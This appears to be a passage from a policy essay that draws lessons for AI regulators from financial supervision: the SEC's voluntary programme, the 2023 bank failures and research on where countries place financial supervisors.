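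The SEC's failed programme is a closer parallel to the current proposals for AI. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. In 2008 Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves to other banks. That September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary testing and make it compulsory "quickly" once the method had been shown to work. The lesson from 2008 is that lawmakers should write the compulsory stage and its start date into the original law.

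Supervisors had access to the banks that failed in 2023 but were slow to act. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the collapse that spring of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them in time. The bank's capital ratio also looked sound because accounting rules let it ignore much of the fall in the value of its bonds.

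These cases weaken the claim that access and independence are enough, though they do not show that supervision by ministries would have worked better. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to wait for one more test, and it would have less reliable measures and be dealing with a company that might lose billions from a delay. A legislature could reduce the temptation by fixing some responses in advance. American law already requires bank regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. For AI, lawmakers could require a delay whenever a developer fails to complete an agreed test, because it is easier to establish whether a test was completed than whether a model is dangerous.

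### Why countries place financial supervision where they do

The economist Donato Masciandaro has studied where countries place financial supervisors, much as Gilardi studied regulators' independence. In *E Pluribus Unum?* (2006) and *Divide et Impera* (2007), he scored how far countries had concentrated the supervision of banking, insurance and securities, and how large a role their central banks played in it. Countries whose central bank was heavily involved tended to divide supervision among several bodies. Those that created a single supervisor usually placed it outside the central bank.

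Masciandaro considers several reasons. Politicians may fear that a central bank with control over the whole financial system would be too powerful. They may also worry that customers of insurers and investment firms would expect the central bank to rescue them as it rescues banks. A central bank with a good reputation can also keep the supervision it already has, leaving less to merge. Countries with better public administration were more likely to unify supervision.

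Fear of an overly powerful body clearly applies to AI too. Of the eighteen governments, only Poland's has given a new body both the power to penalise companies and independence from ministers. But the same fear could lead a government either to divide the work among independent bodies or to keep it in a ministry. Masciandaro's research explains the number of supervisors better than their independence.

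Existing institutions also influence the choice in AI, where communications regulators and data protection authorities have the role that central banks have in finance. Lithuania, for example, chose its communications regulator. A strong reputation does not always get an existing regulator the job, however, and Italy passed over its data protection authority, which was willing to do it. The quality of public administration may matter too, but perhaps because good administration makes formal independence seem less necessary, as it may have done in Denmark.

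The expectation of rescue in finance has no real counterpart in AI, because no public body promises to save AI companies or repay their customers. That could change if a government came to depend on one developer for defence or public services and could not let it fail. The regulator would then have a reason to hide the company's problems, so the government would have a reason to keep the regulator separate from whoever buys the company's models.

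*Inside and Outside the Central Bank* (2008), by Masciandaro, Quintyn and Taylor, found that the quality of a country's government was more closely related to how accountable its financial supervisors were than to how independent they were. Supervisors outside central banks tended to have better rules on both. The study also found little connection between countries' decisions about independence and about accountability. A government that copied a financial regulator's protections for independence when setting up an AI authority could therefore easily omit the duties to publish decisions, explain them to parliament and defend them in court, unless it drafted both sets of rules together.
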